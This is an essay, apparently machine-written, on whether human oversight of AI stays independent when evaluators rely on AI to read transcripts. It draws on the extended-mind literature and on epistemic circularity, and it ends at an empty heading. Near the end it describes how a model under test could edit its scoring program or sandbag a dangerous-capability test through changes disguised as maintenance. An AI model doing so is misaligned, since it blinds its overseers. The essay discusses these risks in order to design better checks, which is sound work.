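# Whether human oversight of AI stays independent when the overseers think with AI

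## What independent human oversight means

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to check AI systems, correct or stop them, and set the rules they run under. An overseer is anyone whose job is to do this, such as an evaluator, reviewer, regulator, official or legislator. More and more overseers now use AI in their work. For example, an evaluator at a government institute has two days to advise whether a new model is safe to release. The tests have produced several hundred pages of transcripts, so she asks a chatbot to summarise them before she decides. The chatbot may make the same mistakes as the model under test, especially if the two share a developer or training data. Her verdict would then look like a second check on the model but repeat the model's mistakes.

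*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from the UK AI Security Institute on software for reading test transcripts, describes one test in which an AI agent had to produce a machine-learning research paper. The agent handed work to sub-agents 79 times, and the whole run came to about 13 million tokens (word fragments), 89% of them in the delegated work. No institute has the staff to read that much for every new model, so evaluators use language models to label and interpret the transcripts. *Transect* warns that this risks "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims", because the judging model produces still more text to interpret, can overstate its confidence, and can make errors that are hard to verify.

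The developer Anthropic described a closer entanglement in the February 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is the safety document that accompanies a release). Staff working under time pressure had used the model to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluation and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could in this way influence the tests meant to measure it. The company did not think the risk significant in this case, because its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous goals and because it had found no evidence of any in Opus 4.6. (Looking for such evidence is, of course, part of evaluating the model.)

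### What overseers do and what they need

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one natural person, typically someone with the authority to influence the system's operation or effects. The paper takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) keeps that purpose and adds that an organisation has to assign oversight to somebody, who then monitors the system and intervenes when something is wrong. It judges oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe.

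The most familiar part of human oversight is catching errors. In a hospital, a radiologist may correct an AI-written report on one patient, or a developer may notice the tool's performance drifting over many patients and retrain it. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the record of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, also includes approving an output, stopping the system, and re-examining a result that somebody contests. The EU AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems cover only some of these tasks.

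Oversight also includes setting rules that apply across outputs, such as what error rate is acceptable and which uses are off limits. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, argues that people can delegate the application of a standard while its authority still traces back to people or institutions. Another purpose of oversight is to make someone answerable for the result. This can survive when the other purposes have failed, since an official who signs a decision she never examined is still answerable for it. Gaube and colleagues worry about this arrangement, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

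Sterz and colleagues name four conditions for an overseer to be effective. She needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, which a malfunctioning stop button would not give her. She needs epistemic access, which means understanding the situation well enough to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. She needs self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and follow through, which she can lose through lack of sleep or a monitoring job so dull that no normal person could stay attentive. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means she has to want to reduce the risks, and somebody with conflicting interests may not.

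Sterz and colleagues treat "independent thinking" as one of the circumstances that support epistemic access, not as a fifth condition. Their example is a judge who sees a computer-generated risk score alongside a defendant's case file. A high score anchors the judge and draws attention to whatever fits it. But they also say that epistemic access is supported by tools that preselect which outputs a person reviews, such as software that sets aside the job applicants whose AI evaluation was obviously fair. Both claims are plausible, but they conflict. The evaluator with hundreds of pages to read knows more after reading a summary than after reading nothing, but she knows only what the summary includes, and she has not inspected how that was selected.

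### Three senses of independence

People who call for independent oversight can mean statistical, causal or institutional independence. Two judges are statistically independent if, given the true answer, knowing that one of them erred doesn't help you predict whether the other did. The definition includes "given the true answer" because two competent judges will agree most of the time simply by being right. Judges are causally independent if neither one's conclusion influences the other's and no common source influences both. An overseer is institutionally independent if she does not depend on the party she oversees for money, access, tools or expertise.

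Suppose two doctors who have never met learned from the same textbook, and the textbook has a dosage wrong. Neither knows what the other concluded, and neither has a conflict of interest, but they will still make the same mistake on the same patients. Because the error comes from a common source, their judgments are neither causally nor statistically independent, and keeping the doctors apart doesn't change that. A language model that both of them consult could cause shared errors in the same way.

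An auditor paid by the company she audits lacks institutional independence, but her findings may still be correct. If she works from the raw records and the fee does not sway her, her errors may be unrelated to the company's. Outsiders still lack a reason to trust her, because a clean report does not show them whether she would have been willing to write a damaging one.

Suppose a reviewer thinks a proof is sound until a colleague points to a gap. She rereads the step, sees the gap and changes her mind. Her conclusion now depends causally on her colleague's, so an editor would be wrong to count them as two separate discoveries of the gap. But the colleague's advice still improved her conclusion. Whether this kind of dependence is harmful depends on how she would have responded to bad advice.

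Separation does not guarantee different errors either. A blurred scan can mislead two radiologists who have nothing in common except the scan.

Procedures mostly aim at influence, probably because it is the easiest of these things to control. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI in safety engineering, defines independent analysis as human analysts and the AI system exchanging no information until a lead analyst combines their results. This prevents influence during the work, but it cannot undo what the analysts and the AI have both learned from the same textbook. Choosing independent reviewers at the hiring stage does not settle the matter permanently either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI systems write, defend and test, treats a person's independence from a machine as "a property of the pair that erodes with exposure". On that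 view, a reviewer can remain organisationally independent of the people who built a tool while losing her independence from the tool itself.

### How early the AI comes in

You can learn more about an overseer's judgment from when the AI's output entered her reasoning than from the fact that she used AI, which reveals very little.

The latest point at which the evaluator might use AI is after she has finished. She has read the transcripts, reached a view and written her memo, and she asks a chatbot to fix the grammar. Her judgment is still unassisted, because she reached it before seeing any AI output on the question. The risk is small, but the chatbot may turn a hedged claim into a flat one. Siddique's model allows for such slips by including a probability that work that looked like mere formatting contains some of the safety reasoning.

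Looking up facts comes earlier, while she is still thinking, and from here on her judgment is assisted. She asks the chatbot what an older model scored on the same test. The answer may be wrong, but she knows what she asked and can check it if she looks outside the chatbot's reply. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes errors that are almost impossible to recognise within a document and can be found only when somebody opens the court judgment or paper it cites.

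A summary comes even earlier, because the overseer reads it before the evidence. The choice of what she looks at comes earlier still. If a tool flags twelve transcripts out of four hundred, all her later thinking will be about those twelve.

A proposed verdict is harder to classify because its effect depends on when she sees it. It is a second opinion if she has already written down her own view. But if she sees it first, her task changes from deciding whether the model is safe to deciding whether to disagree with the verdict.

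An overseer's uses of AI matter most when they come early, because every later step inherits their errors, and when they are invisible, because they give her nothing to object to. She can read and dispute a wrong verdict, but not a passage that was left out of a summary. Gaube and colleagues divide successful monitoring into having the relevant information available, detecting it and interpreting it correctly. A tool that picks the transcripts affects availability, and if it leaves out the telling one, she can't interpret it, however skilled she is.

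Siddique calls this narrowing the competence shadow, and attributes it less to what the AI presents than to "what it prevents from being considered". His example is a robot for elderly people's homes. An AI system trained on general robotics literature might organise its list of hazards around mechanical failure and collisions, and miss the ways a resident with dementia could misunderstand the robot. Each item on the list may be sound, but an engineer who starts from it will find it easier to add another collision than to consider how the resident might behave. She will also tend to spend her time checking the list, which is a bounded task, rather than looking for what it lacks. If she finds a hazard that the AI missed, she may doubt herself and drop it. Her managers may also give her less time because they saw the AI finish a draft in minutes.

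In Siddique's model these effects multiply. To illustrate with made-up figures, if the framing, the pull towards verification and the self-doubt each leave the engineer with 80% of her ability to find new hazards, together they leave her with about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The paper is theoretical, and even its specific numbers, such as 60 to 70% of effort going to verification, are Siddique's estimates, but its comparison of ways of working is still useful. All four effects operate when the AI goes first. If the engineer does her own analysis and then asks the AI for gaps, the framing and the pull towards verification disappear, but the self-doubt and the time pressure remain.

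Besides timing, independence depends on what people do with an output once they have it, and people differ in this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, this bias has led people in aviation and monitoring tasks to overlook problems that an automated system failed to flag and to act on the system's wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit code, uses the standard names for these mistakes, errors of omission and errors of commission. The evaluator makes an error of omission if she never looks for sabotage because the summary mentions none. She makes an error of commission if she repeats the summary's false statement that the model refused a dangerous request.

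Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with systems that work well, since it is then rational to focus elsewhere. Attributing it to laziness would therefore be unfair. After a long stretch without bad consequences, people can develop what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness".

Over-reliance is narrower than automation bias, which is a disposition. It means following wrong AI advice in a case the person would have judged correctly alone. Researchers can count these losses if they know how people do on the same cases without help. If the evaluator follows bad advice on a question she would have got wrong anyway, she and the AI have made a shared error (a mistake on the same case, so that neither catches the other's), but the advice has not made her result worse. People can also rely on a tool too little, for example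 when they stop using a good one after too many false alarms.

### Why a second check has to fail on different cases

Although advice often improves a judgment, independence is still valuable, mostly because two checks that tend to miss the same cases catch fewer dangerous cases between them. The chance that both miss a dangerous case is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses it given that the first did. Suppose an automated monitor and a human reviewer each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If their misses are statistically independent, 1% of dangerous cases get past both. If the reviewer misses exactly the cases the monitor misses, 10% get past both, and she adds no protection even though she catches 90% of dangerous cases.

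The relevant figure is therefore how often the human is right when the AI is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 questions from tasks such as detecting deception and recognising unsafe plans by AI agents. At least three crowd workers judged each question, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. Without assistance, the committees were right on 62.5% of questions and the AI model Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

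Even these unassisted committees' errors were not statistically independent of Sonnet's. The committees correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, against about 76% of those it got right, presumably in part because some questions are hard for everybody. The committee and Sonnet both failed on 22% of questions, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their errors had been independent. The errors of two models, Sonnet and Google's Gemini, were more strongly correlated (0.60) than those of humans and a model (0.41).

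In another condition, Sonnet offered the workers up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order and with no indication of its confidence. The committees' overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but this hid a drop from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong. That puts the share of all questions that both Sonnet and the committees got wrong at nearly 28%. Shi and colleagues call this a comparison between conditions, not proof that the help caused the drop, and crowd workers are not professional evaluators.

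Different errors are also useful only if someone can act on them. Shi and colleagues tried rules for choosing between the human answer and the AI's, but on average these did no better than the more accurate of the two alone. Safety decisions can sometimes use a cruder rule that holds the release if either the human or the AI check objects. Nobody then has to know which check is right, but the rule causes false alarms when the objecting check is wrong. On 15.5% of questions, the unassisted committees were wrong and Sonnet was right.

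Shi and colleagues also tested a form of help in which Gemini split each task into parts and filled in its highest-confidence answers. Committees with this help were slightly more accurate overall than unassisted ones (64.5% compared with 62.5%). But they were a much weaker check on Gemini, because their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong by itself was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% for unassisted committees.

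## Whether an overseer who thinks with AI becomes part of the system overseen

In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, committees helped by Gemini were a weaker check on Gemini than committees without its help. The obvious explanation is that the workers saw an answer and leaned towards it. Some work in the philosophy of mind suggests a stranger description, in which the helper becomes part of whoever is judging. An overseer who thinks with AI would then be partly AI herself, and it is hard to see how she could be an independent check on it.

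### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, defended what philosophers now call the extended mind thesis, the claim that outside resources can be literal parts of a person's thinking if they play the right role. (A footnote explains that the two names appear in order of how strongly each believed it.)

Clark and Chalmers start with the computer game Tetris, in which players judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Players often turn the shape on the screen to find out whether it fits, which takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button. Turning it in the mind takes about a second. If a brain implant did the same rotation, most people would call it thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason not to call it thinking when a player does it with a button. Their parity principle is that a process outside the head is part of thinking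 if we would readily call it that inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example involves two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

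Not every notebook would qualify. Clark and Chalmers are confident that three things about Otto's matter: he rarely acts without consulting it, he can get at the information easily, and he automatically endorses what he finds there. They are less sure about a fourth, that he had consciously endorsed each entry and wrote it down for that reason. A guidebook that he consulted once would probably not count. In 1998 they thought the Internet would not count either, except for someone unusually computer-reliant, skilled with the technology and trusting, a description that now fits many people. They conclude that Otto himself is best regarded as a combination of a biological organism and outside resources.

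### The argument from Otto to the evaluator

Now take the evaluator who reads test transcripts with a chatbot's help. If Otto includes his notebook, perhaps she includes her chatbot. The argument against her independence would run as follows:

1. An outside resource that meets the conditions is part of the thinker.
2. Some overseers' AI tools meet them.
3. So the agent who judges the AI system includes an AI.
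4. Independent oversight requires an overseer distinct from what she oversees.
5. So oversight by these overseers is not independent.

Premise 1 is controversial among philosophers. *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability* (Oliveira, 2025) reviews the standard objections, including Kenneth Aizawa's charge that the thesis confuses being coupled to a thinking process with being part of one. For example, a violinist continually adjusts to the acoustics of the hall, but the hall does not play the violin. Clark replies that coupling was never supposed to be enough. A neuron isn't intrinsically cognitive either, and it counts as part of the mind only because of its role in the whole system.

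The philosopher Brie Gertler objects on different grounds, holding that only occurrent states, the ones a person is having at the moment, are strictly part of the self. Her view places both Otto's notebook and Inga's stored memory outside the mind. Clark and Chalmers foresaw this reply and called it extreme, but granted that it may be the most consistent way to deny that Otto has the belief. The view would exclude the chatbot from the evaluator's self, along with nearly everything she learned in training, which is an odd result if we want to know whose judgment her employer is relying on.

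The parity principle is hard to apply to AI for another reason. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) note in *AI Extenders* that the principle depends on a likeness between inner and outer processes, so it fails when a tool does something no brain could do. We can ask what we would call it if the evaluator summarised one transcript in her head, but it's much less clear what we would call it if she processed 13 million tokens that way in two days.

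Hernández-Orallo and Vold therefore use a different definition, in which a cognitive extender is something outside the person that is coupled to her thinking and improves it. If the extender is removed, she loses all of the improvement and may end up worse off than before she had it (skill loss is discussed later). Someone who regularly uses a translation program interactively, learns where it fails and corrects it is extended by it, and may translate better than either could alone. Someone who sends the program a novel and accepts whatever comes back has outsourced the work instead. They write the extended person as A[E], a human A with an extender E, and distinguish this from the collective A + E, in which two parties work together.

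They also say that E must lack autonomy, since otherwise the arrangement is a collaboration. This bears on premise 2. An evaluator who discusses a difficult passage with a chatbot might be an A[E]. One who has a team of AI agents read four hundred transcripts overnight and report in the morning is more like a manager with contractors. As AI tools do longer stretches of work by themselves, overseers will depend on them more, but the tools will be less like parts of an extended mind.

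### The dilemma of endorsement

Premise 2 has a more serious problem. Otto does not fact-check his notebook, and under the third condition this is partly why the notebook counts as part of him. If the evaluator automatically accepts her chatbot's summary, she has extended her mind and stopped checking. If she scrutinises it, she is still checking, but the chatbot is an outside source and premise 2 is false of her. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) treats the second case as good practice. It describes a well-used language model as "consulted, not extended", because such models produce just the kind of output that people should not endorse automatically.

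I think this dilemma is the main problem for the argument, because it makes the philosophy of mind unnecessary. If the evaluator accepts summaries without checking them, her manager can object to that without having to show that the chatbot is part of her.

The fourth condition, if we keep it, is a further problem for premise 2. Otto endorsed each entry before it went into the notebook, so he had a chance to reject it. Nobody has yet endorsed a summary that a model has just generated. The evaluator's own notes, stored in an AI tool and retrieved word for word, would be much closer to Otto's case.

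One way around the dilemma is to say that automatic endorsement comes in degrees. Inga trusts her memory, but if she recalled that the museum was in New Jersey, she would stop and think. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on and doesn't question its directions when everything seems to go well. She may be extended by the app and still be ready to overrule it. This answer works tolerably for the driver, who will notice if a road is closed, but less well for the evaluator, because a fluent summary that omits an act of sabotage gives no sign that anything is wrong.

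Oliveira suggests checking the tool instead of each output. He adds "maintainability" to the usual conditions for an extended mind, which requires the human to keep evaluating the outside component and to remain the one who decides whether to keep using it. The evaluator could then accept most summaries without checking them, provided she regularly tests whether the chatbot is still reliable enough to justify this.

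Spot-checking protects her better against common errors than rare ones. Suppose she reads 20 of the 400 transcripts in full, chosen at random, and compares them with their summaries. If the chatbot has misreported 40 of the 400, her sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them, so she will probably find out that the tool is unreliable. If it has misreported only one, which in safety testing may be the one that matters, the chance is 5%.

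Clark returned to the subject in 2025 in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on compulsive information-seeking with chatbots, he argued that generative AI can in principle be part of an extended mind, and recommended "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that keep delegated thinking from degrading the person's own. On this view, we should be as choosy about which mental processes we let AI replace as we are about what we let into our biological minds. *Doom Researching* distinguishes augmentation, such as fetching a reference or converting a unit, from substitution, such as summarising literature that the researcher would otherwise have read and synthesised. In the extreme case, the researcher lets AI determine which questions matter and what to conclude.

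This is sensible advice, and it shows that a leading defender of the thesis does not recommend trusting a chatbot the way Otto trusts his notebook. But it also weakens the comparison with Otto, who could safely do without such habits because nobody else wrote in his notebook.

A defender of the argument could drop the requirement of automatic endorsement. Margondai and colleagues prefer the idea of AI extenders because Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition does not include this requirement. A careful evaluator could then count as extended by a chatbot even though she scrutinises it. Premise 2 would still hold, but the conclusion would be much less alarming, because this evaluator would still catch mistakes, or at least those that show in the summary.

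### Which AI is in the judge

Even if premises 1 and 2 are true, Telakivi and colleagues give a reason to doubt that 3 follows. They hold that the question of what makes up a cognitive system is separate from the question of what makes up an agent, even though an agent needs cognitive capacities. Their imaginary cases include Mari, whose impulse control is so impaired that she cannot choose freely until she wears a smart shirt that strengthens it, and Jari, whose memory enhancer sometimes feeds him vivid images of events that never happened. The two devices might be equally entangled with their users' thinking. Yet it seems natural to say that Mari and her shirt together are a moral agent, while Jari alone is a moral agent whom his device obstructs.

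Telakivi and colleagues are concerned with moral responsibility, but the same asymmetry would be a problem for the argument about oversight. A chatbot that helped the evaluator see more would count as part of her as a judge, while one that misled her would count as outside interference. We would then have to know whether the chatbot was misleading her before we could say whether it was part of her, so we could not use Premise 3 as evidence that something had gone wrong.

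The step to the conclusion has a more obvious gap. An evaluator's judgment can include an AI without including the AI she is judging. The argument works only if the two are the same system, and "the same system" could mean several things.

They might mean the same running copy. She would be using that copy if she asked the tested model, in the same session, to explain what it had just done. Otherwise this rarely happens, so on this reading the argument applies to almost nobody.

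The "system" might mean the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and every copy of the model shares. A fresh copy doesn't remember what the tested copy did, but it will tend to misread the same passages. If training gave the model a harmful goal, the fresh copy probably has it too. This is why it mattered that Anthropic's staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for evaluating Opus 4.6.

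A model from the same family as the tested model has different weights, but largely the same developers and methods and probably much of the same training data. People have to measure how many of the tested model's errors it shares. Using a model from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Sonnet and Gemini come from competitors, but their errors were still correlated in the study by Shi and colleagues.

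Finally, people might mean only that the same company makes both models. Even if the models were technically very different, the evaluator would still depend on the firm she was evaluating, which could change, restrict or withdraw her tool.

I don't think any of these is the correct meaning of "the same system". Someone worried about shared error should ask how similar the two models' training was, which is a matter of degree, while someone worried about institutional independence should ask who controls the tool. An evaluator who used the tested company's model under a contract that barred the company from changing anything could do well on control but badly on shared error.

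Some writers use a much broader notion of merging. *Instrumental succession* describes humans and AI as already merging, partly because people built language models out of human thought, and calls it misleading to treat the two as distinct entities. In that sense everybody has merged with AI to some extent, even an inspector who has never used a chatbot, so the notion can't help us identify the overseers whose judgment is compromised.

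Premise 4 is also doubtful as it stands, because people do check themselves. A proofreader finds her own typos the next morning, and an accountant adds up a column from the top and then from the bottom. These checks work because the second attempt tends to go wrong in different places from the first. They fail when the mistake comes from something the person still believes. Someone who thinks that seven eights are fifty-four will get the same wrong answer every time. So one agent can sometimes provide two useful checks, while the two doctors with the same faulty textbook provide only one.

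Premise 4 is right about trust. Outsiders need a reason to believe a clean report, as they do when a company pays its own auditor. Keeping the overseer distinct from the system overseen helps give them one, even when it doesn't change how many errors the overseer finds.

### The inspector's notebook

So the argument fails, or at least proves much less than it seemed to. But the worry behind it doesn't depend on the argument, as a variation on Otto's case shows.

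An inspector with a failing memory visits a chemical plant every month. Like Otto, she writes everything down and trusts her notebook completely. Last month she found that valve 14, which should open at 6 bar, opened only at 9, and she wrote a reminder to test it again. A plant employee then gets hold of the notebook, changes the 9 to a 6 and erases the reminder. On her next visit, she uses her notes to decide what to inspect, skips valve 14, and signs the certificate.

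Clark and Chalmers ask nearly the same question, whether Otto believes information that somebody has planted in his notebook, and decline to give a categorical answer. If the notebook is part of the inspector's mind, the firm has altered her memory. She already believes that the valve is sound before she reads the entry, much as "Twin Otto", who wrote down the wrong address, believes that the museum is on 51st Street. If the notebook is only a tool, the firm has forged a record, and she acquires the false belief when she reads it. Either way she doesn't test the valve, and she could take the same precautions of locking the notebook away, keeping a duplicate at her office or testing every valve again.

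The two descriptions may differ morally. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment can matter morally as much as interfering with the person, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold want extended minds protected from interference without permission. So the inspector may have a graver complaint if the notebook is part of her. But the people living next to the plant are in the same danger either way. Telakivi and colleagues report a similar conclusion by Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, who hold that the largest open questions about responsibility, autonomy and manipulation stay the same whether a device is part of the mind or only affects it.

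The philosopher Kim Sterelny thought that we have to be suspicious of the outside world in a way we don't of our own memory. As Parsell (2006) recounts, Sterelny objected to the extended mind thesis that the world outside the head is full of contested claims and deliberate deception. We have to guard the information we take from it, and it seems we can't do that while endorsing it automatically. Parsell replied that guarding need not add to a person's mental load if she can shift the work to her surroundings. A lock can guard the notebook, for example, and the inspector can go on trusting her entries as long as she has reason to trust the lock. For an overseer's AI tool, the guard is often another AI system, which raises the problem of epistemic circularity, relying on a source to establish that the same source is reliable.

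The firm doesn't need to forge anything, either. Suppose it supplies the notebook, with columns for pressure and temperature but none for corrosion. The inspector writes every entry herself, and all of them are true, but after a few months she has stopped thinking about corrosion, even if no one at the firm intended that. An AI-written list of hazards can narrow an engineer's attention in the same way, as Siddique argued.

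Or suppose that the firm has a key to her office and never uses it. Her records are accurate, but outsiders have to take the firm's word for that. A developer that can update the model behind an overseer's tool is in the same position as the firm. Even after an honest update, the overseer is using a different tool from the one she tested. Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend that those who certify AI extenders look especially at what happens when an extender changes or stops working.

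They also anticipate that firms could exploit the arrangement. Where the law forbids an autonomous system, or requires a human in the loop to supervise it, a company has a reason to employ an extended human instead. This formally satisfies the rule, since a person is present and can take the blame, but the AI supplies the judgment. If E is the system the rule was meant to control, having A[E] supervise it adds little oversight.

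### Regulating the pair

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the extended mind. They accept something like premise 3 and give up the ideal in premise 4. They argue that the human and the AI form one cognitive system, because AI systems already affect what people notice, how they frame their choices and when they decide. On their view, misalignment is a property of that whole system, and safety has to come from "co-regulation", in which each part constrains the other, rather than from an outside human constraining a separate machine.

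They argue that better-designed tools would not be enough. Traditional advice on automation, they say, assumes that a human supervisor can always recover control, but that assumption fails once the tool has changed the habits of thought she needs to supervise it. They borrow the term "System 0" for AI processing that filters a person's options before she starts to deliberate, though they acknowledge that this is a theoretical proposal that still needs direct empirical support. Their practical recommendations are more familiar ones. Tools should show where information came from, communicate uncertainty, let people compare sources and prompt them to verify when the stakes are high, while people keep responsibility for goals and value judgments.

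This is partly right. Testing the model alone would not have shown how poorly the committees that Sonnet advised did on Sonnet's mistakes. That requires testing people and AI together. Gutoreva and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework, and that continuous two-way integration may occur only with sustained use, or only for some tasks and people.

But if the human and the AI have to be safe as a pair, and nobody can judge the pair from outside, some of its errors will go unnoticed. The human will catch some of the AI's mistakes and the AI some of the human's, but neither will catch a mistake they both make. Events sometimes expose a shared mistake, as when Twin Otto follows his notebook to 51st Street and finds no museum there. Overseers often can't wait for that, because they test a model before release to find dangers before anyone encounters them.

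Gutoreva and colleagues propose a measure that runs into this difficulty. It would gauge how tightly a human and an AI are coupled by how far the human's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. If an evaluator and her chatbot never diverge, they may both be right every time, or she may have stopped thinking. A researcher can't tell which from the measure alone, and also needs either the correct answers or a judgment that someone reached without that chatbot. Shi and colleagues had both an answer key and a set of unassisted committees.

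Gutoreva and colleagues could reply that they never meant to abolish outside checks. They address their design principles to engineers and governance bodies, who presumably stand outside any particular pair of evaluator and AI tools and can compare pairs. On this reading, they sensibly recommend inspecting the evaluator together with her tools, but they no longer offer a replacement for external oversight. The people in those governance bodies also use AI, and if they use the same models as the pairs they inspect, they may overlook the same errors.

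## Whether an AI system can be checked with its own help

When overseers use an AI system to help decide whether that system, or a close relative of it, is reliable, their check is epistemically circular. They are doing something similar to an inspector who suspects that somebody has altered her notebook and tries to find out by reading the notebook, which can't tell her. But people can't always avoid circular checks, and some of them work well.

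### Gauges and newspapers

The philosopher William Alston discussed the problem in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), with sense perception as his main example. Suppose you argue that your senses are reliable because they have a good record. Yesterday you seemed to see a cup on the table, and there was one. The same goes for thousands of other objects. This argument already relies on your senses, because you know there was a cup from seeing it, or perhaps touching it. It differs from the circular arguments that logic textbooks warn about, in which the conclusion is one of the premises.

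Alston held that such an argument can justify its conclusion if the senses are in fact reliable. That does little to help someone who wants to know whether they are. As he pointed out in *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993), a crystal-ball gazer could defend crystal balls in the same way, using each vision both as the claim being tested and as the evidence that it is true.

Jonathan Vogel (2000), in *Reliabilism Leveled*, described a driver called Roxanne who trusts her petrol gauge without ever having checked it. Whenever she looks at it, she forms two beliefs, that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full. From these she notes that the gauge was right this time, and after a few months she concludes that it is always right. The gauge does work, but her record of its successes doesn't justify her conclusion, because she took both the reading and the level of the tank from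 the gauge every time.

Philosophers call Roxanne's procedure bootstrapping. Vogel used it against reliabilism, roughly the view that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it. On that view, Roxanne seems to know everything she needs to conclude that her gauge is reliable. Stewart Cohen (2002), in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, argued that the same problem arises for any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable. But if people must check every source before they trust it, it's hard to see what they could check their senses with. Philosophers still disagree about how to solve the problem, but hardly anyone thinks that Roxanne has tested her gauge.

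In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes someone who buys more copies of the morning paper to make sure that what the first one said is true. A second copy will probably show a number that is smudged in the first, but it can't reveal that the reporter got the story wrong. Similarly, running the same AI model twice may expose a random slip, but the second run will tend to repeat anything the model has learned wrongly.

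A better check would need to satisfy David Christensen's independence principle, which he proposed for disagreements between people in papers such as *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011). Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one calculates that they owe $43 each while the other gets $45. The first friend can't reason that the answer is $43, so the second must have slipped. She has to assess her friend's reliability, and her own, on grounds that don't depend on the disputed calculation, such as who is usually better at arithmetic or who has drunk more wine. Similarly, an overseer deciding whether to trust a model's reasoning needs grounds that don't come from that reasoning.

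### When a circle is harmless

If overseers applied the principle to everything a model had touched, they would throw away some good evidence. An eye test relies on the eyes being tested, but it can still reveal poor sight because people who have it can't read the bottom row. Roxanne's procedure can support the gauge but never count against it. Michael Titelbaum (2010), in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls such investigations "no-lose".

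This suggests asking whether a circular check could have exposed a bad source. The answer is usually a matter of degree. The odds that a source is bad after it passes a check equal the odds beforehand times the chance that a bad source passes, divided by the chance that a good one does. Suppose an overseer thinks a model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and suppose a sound model would always pass. A pass lowers her estimate only to about 9.5% if a flawed model would pass 95% of the time, but to about 2% if it would pass 20% of the time.

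She also has to say what she means by "bad". The optician's chart will find short sight but not colour blindness.

The crudest way to check an AI system with its own help is to ask it whether it is honest. Most dishonest systems will say yes, just as an honest one would, so overseers learn almost nothing from that answer. A confession would be more informative, but overseers can't count on getting one. It also doesn't help much if the system expresses doubts about itself. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model released with two levels of safeguards), Mythos 5.1 often remarked in interviews about its circumstances that it might be answering positively only because of its training. This caveat is sensible, but training could have produced it too.

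Anthropic learned more about Mythos 5.1's honesty by giving it chances to be dishonest. When instructed to assert things it knew to be false, the model complied more often than other recent Claude models if it judged the falsehood to be low-harm. The test still relied entirely on the model's own output, but it could produce an unfavorable result, and in this case it did.

Mathematics offers a much clearer case. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. To formalise a proof is to rewrite it in a language that a proof checker can read. The checker is an ordinary program that tests each step against fixed logical rules. It rejects an invalid step whether the AI that wrote it was careful, confused or malicious. An overseer can therefore accept the proof without trusting the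 AI, which meets Christensen's requirement about as well as any check could.

People still have to read the statement of the theorem and its definitions. If an AI defines a term slightly wrongly, it may correctly prove something easier than what people wanted. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so reading it is manageable. The AI must also have had no chance to alter the checker.

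Now suppose the AI does get to alter the checker. An evaluator's scoring program keeps crashing, and she asks the model under test to fix it. Many repairs would be harmless, and she would still see a bad result if the model did badly. But if the model wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, it could give a wrong date in the test, change the scoring program to match, and get full marks without intending to cheat.

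A model that wanted to cheat on a test of dangerous abilities might lower its own score rather than raise it, because a low score is the reassuring result. It could shorten a time limit so that long tasks fail, and the change might look like routine maintenance.

The evaluator can leave the repair to the model and still check that the repaired program is able to report bad results. She can run it on old answers whose correct marks she already knows, or include a few transcripts of successful dangerous behaviour to see whether it detects them. This works only if she prepares the examples without the model's help, and it will miss any fault that the examples don't trigger.

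### The Opus 4.6 evaluation

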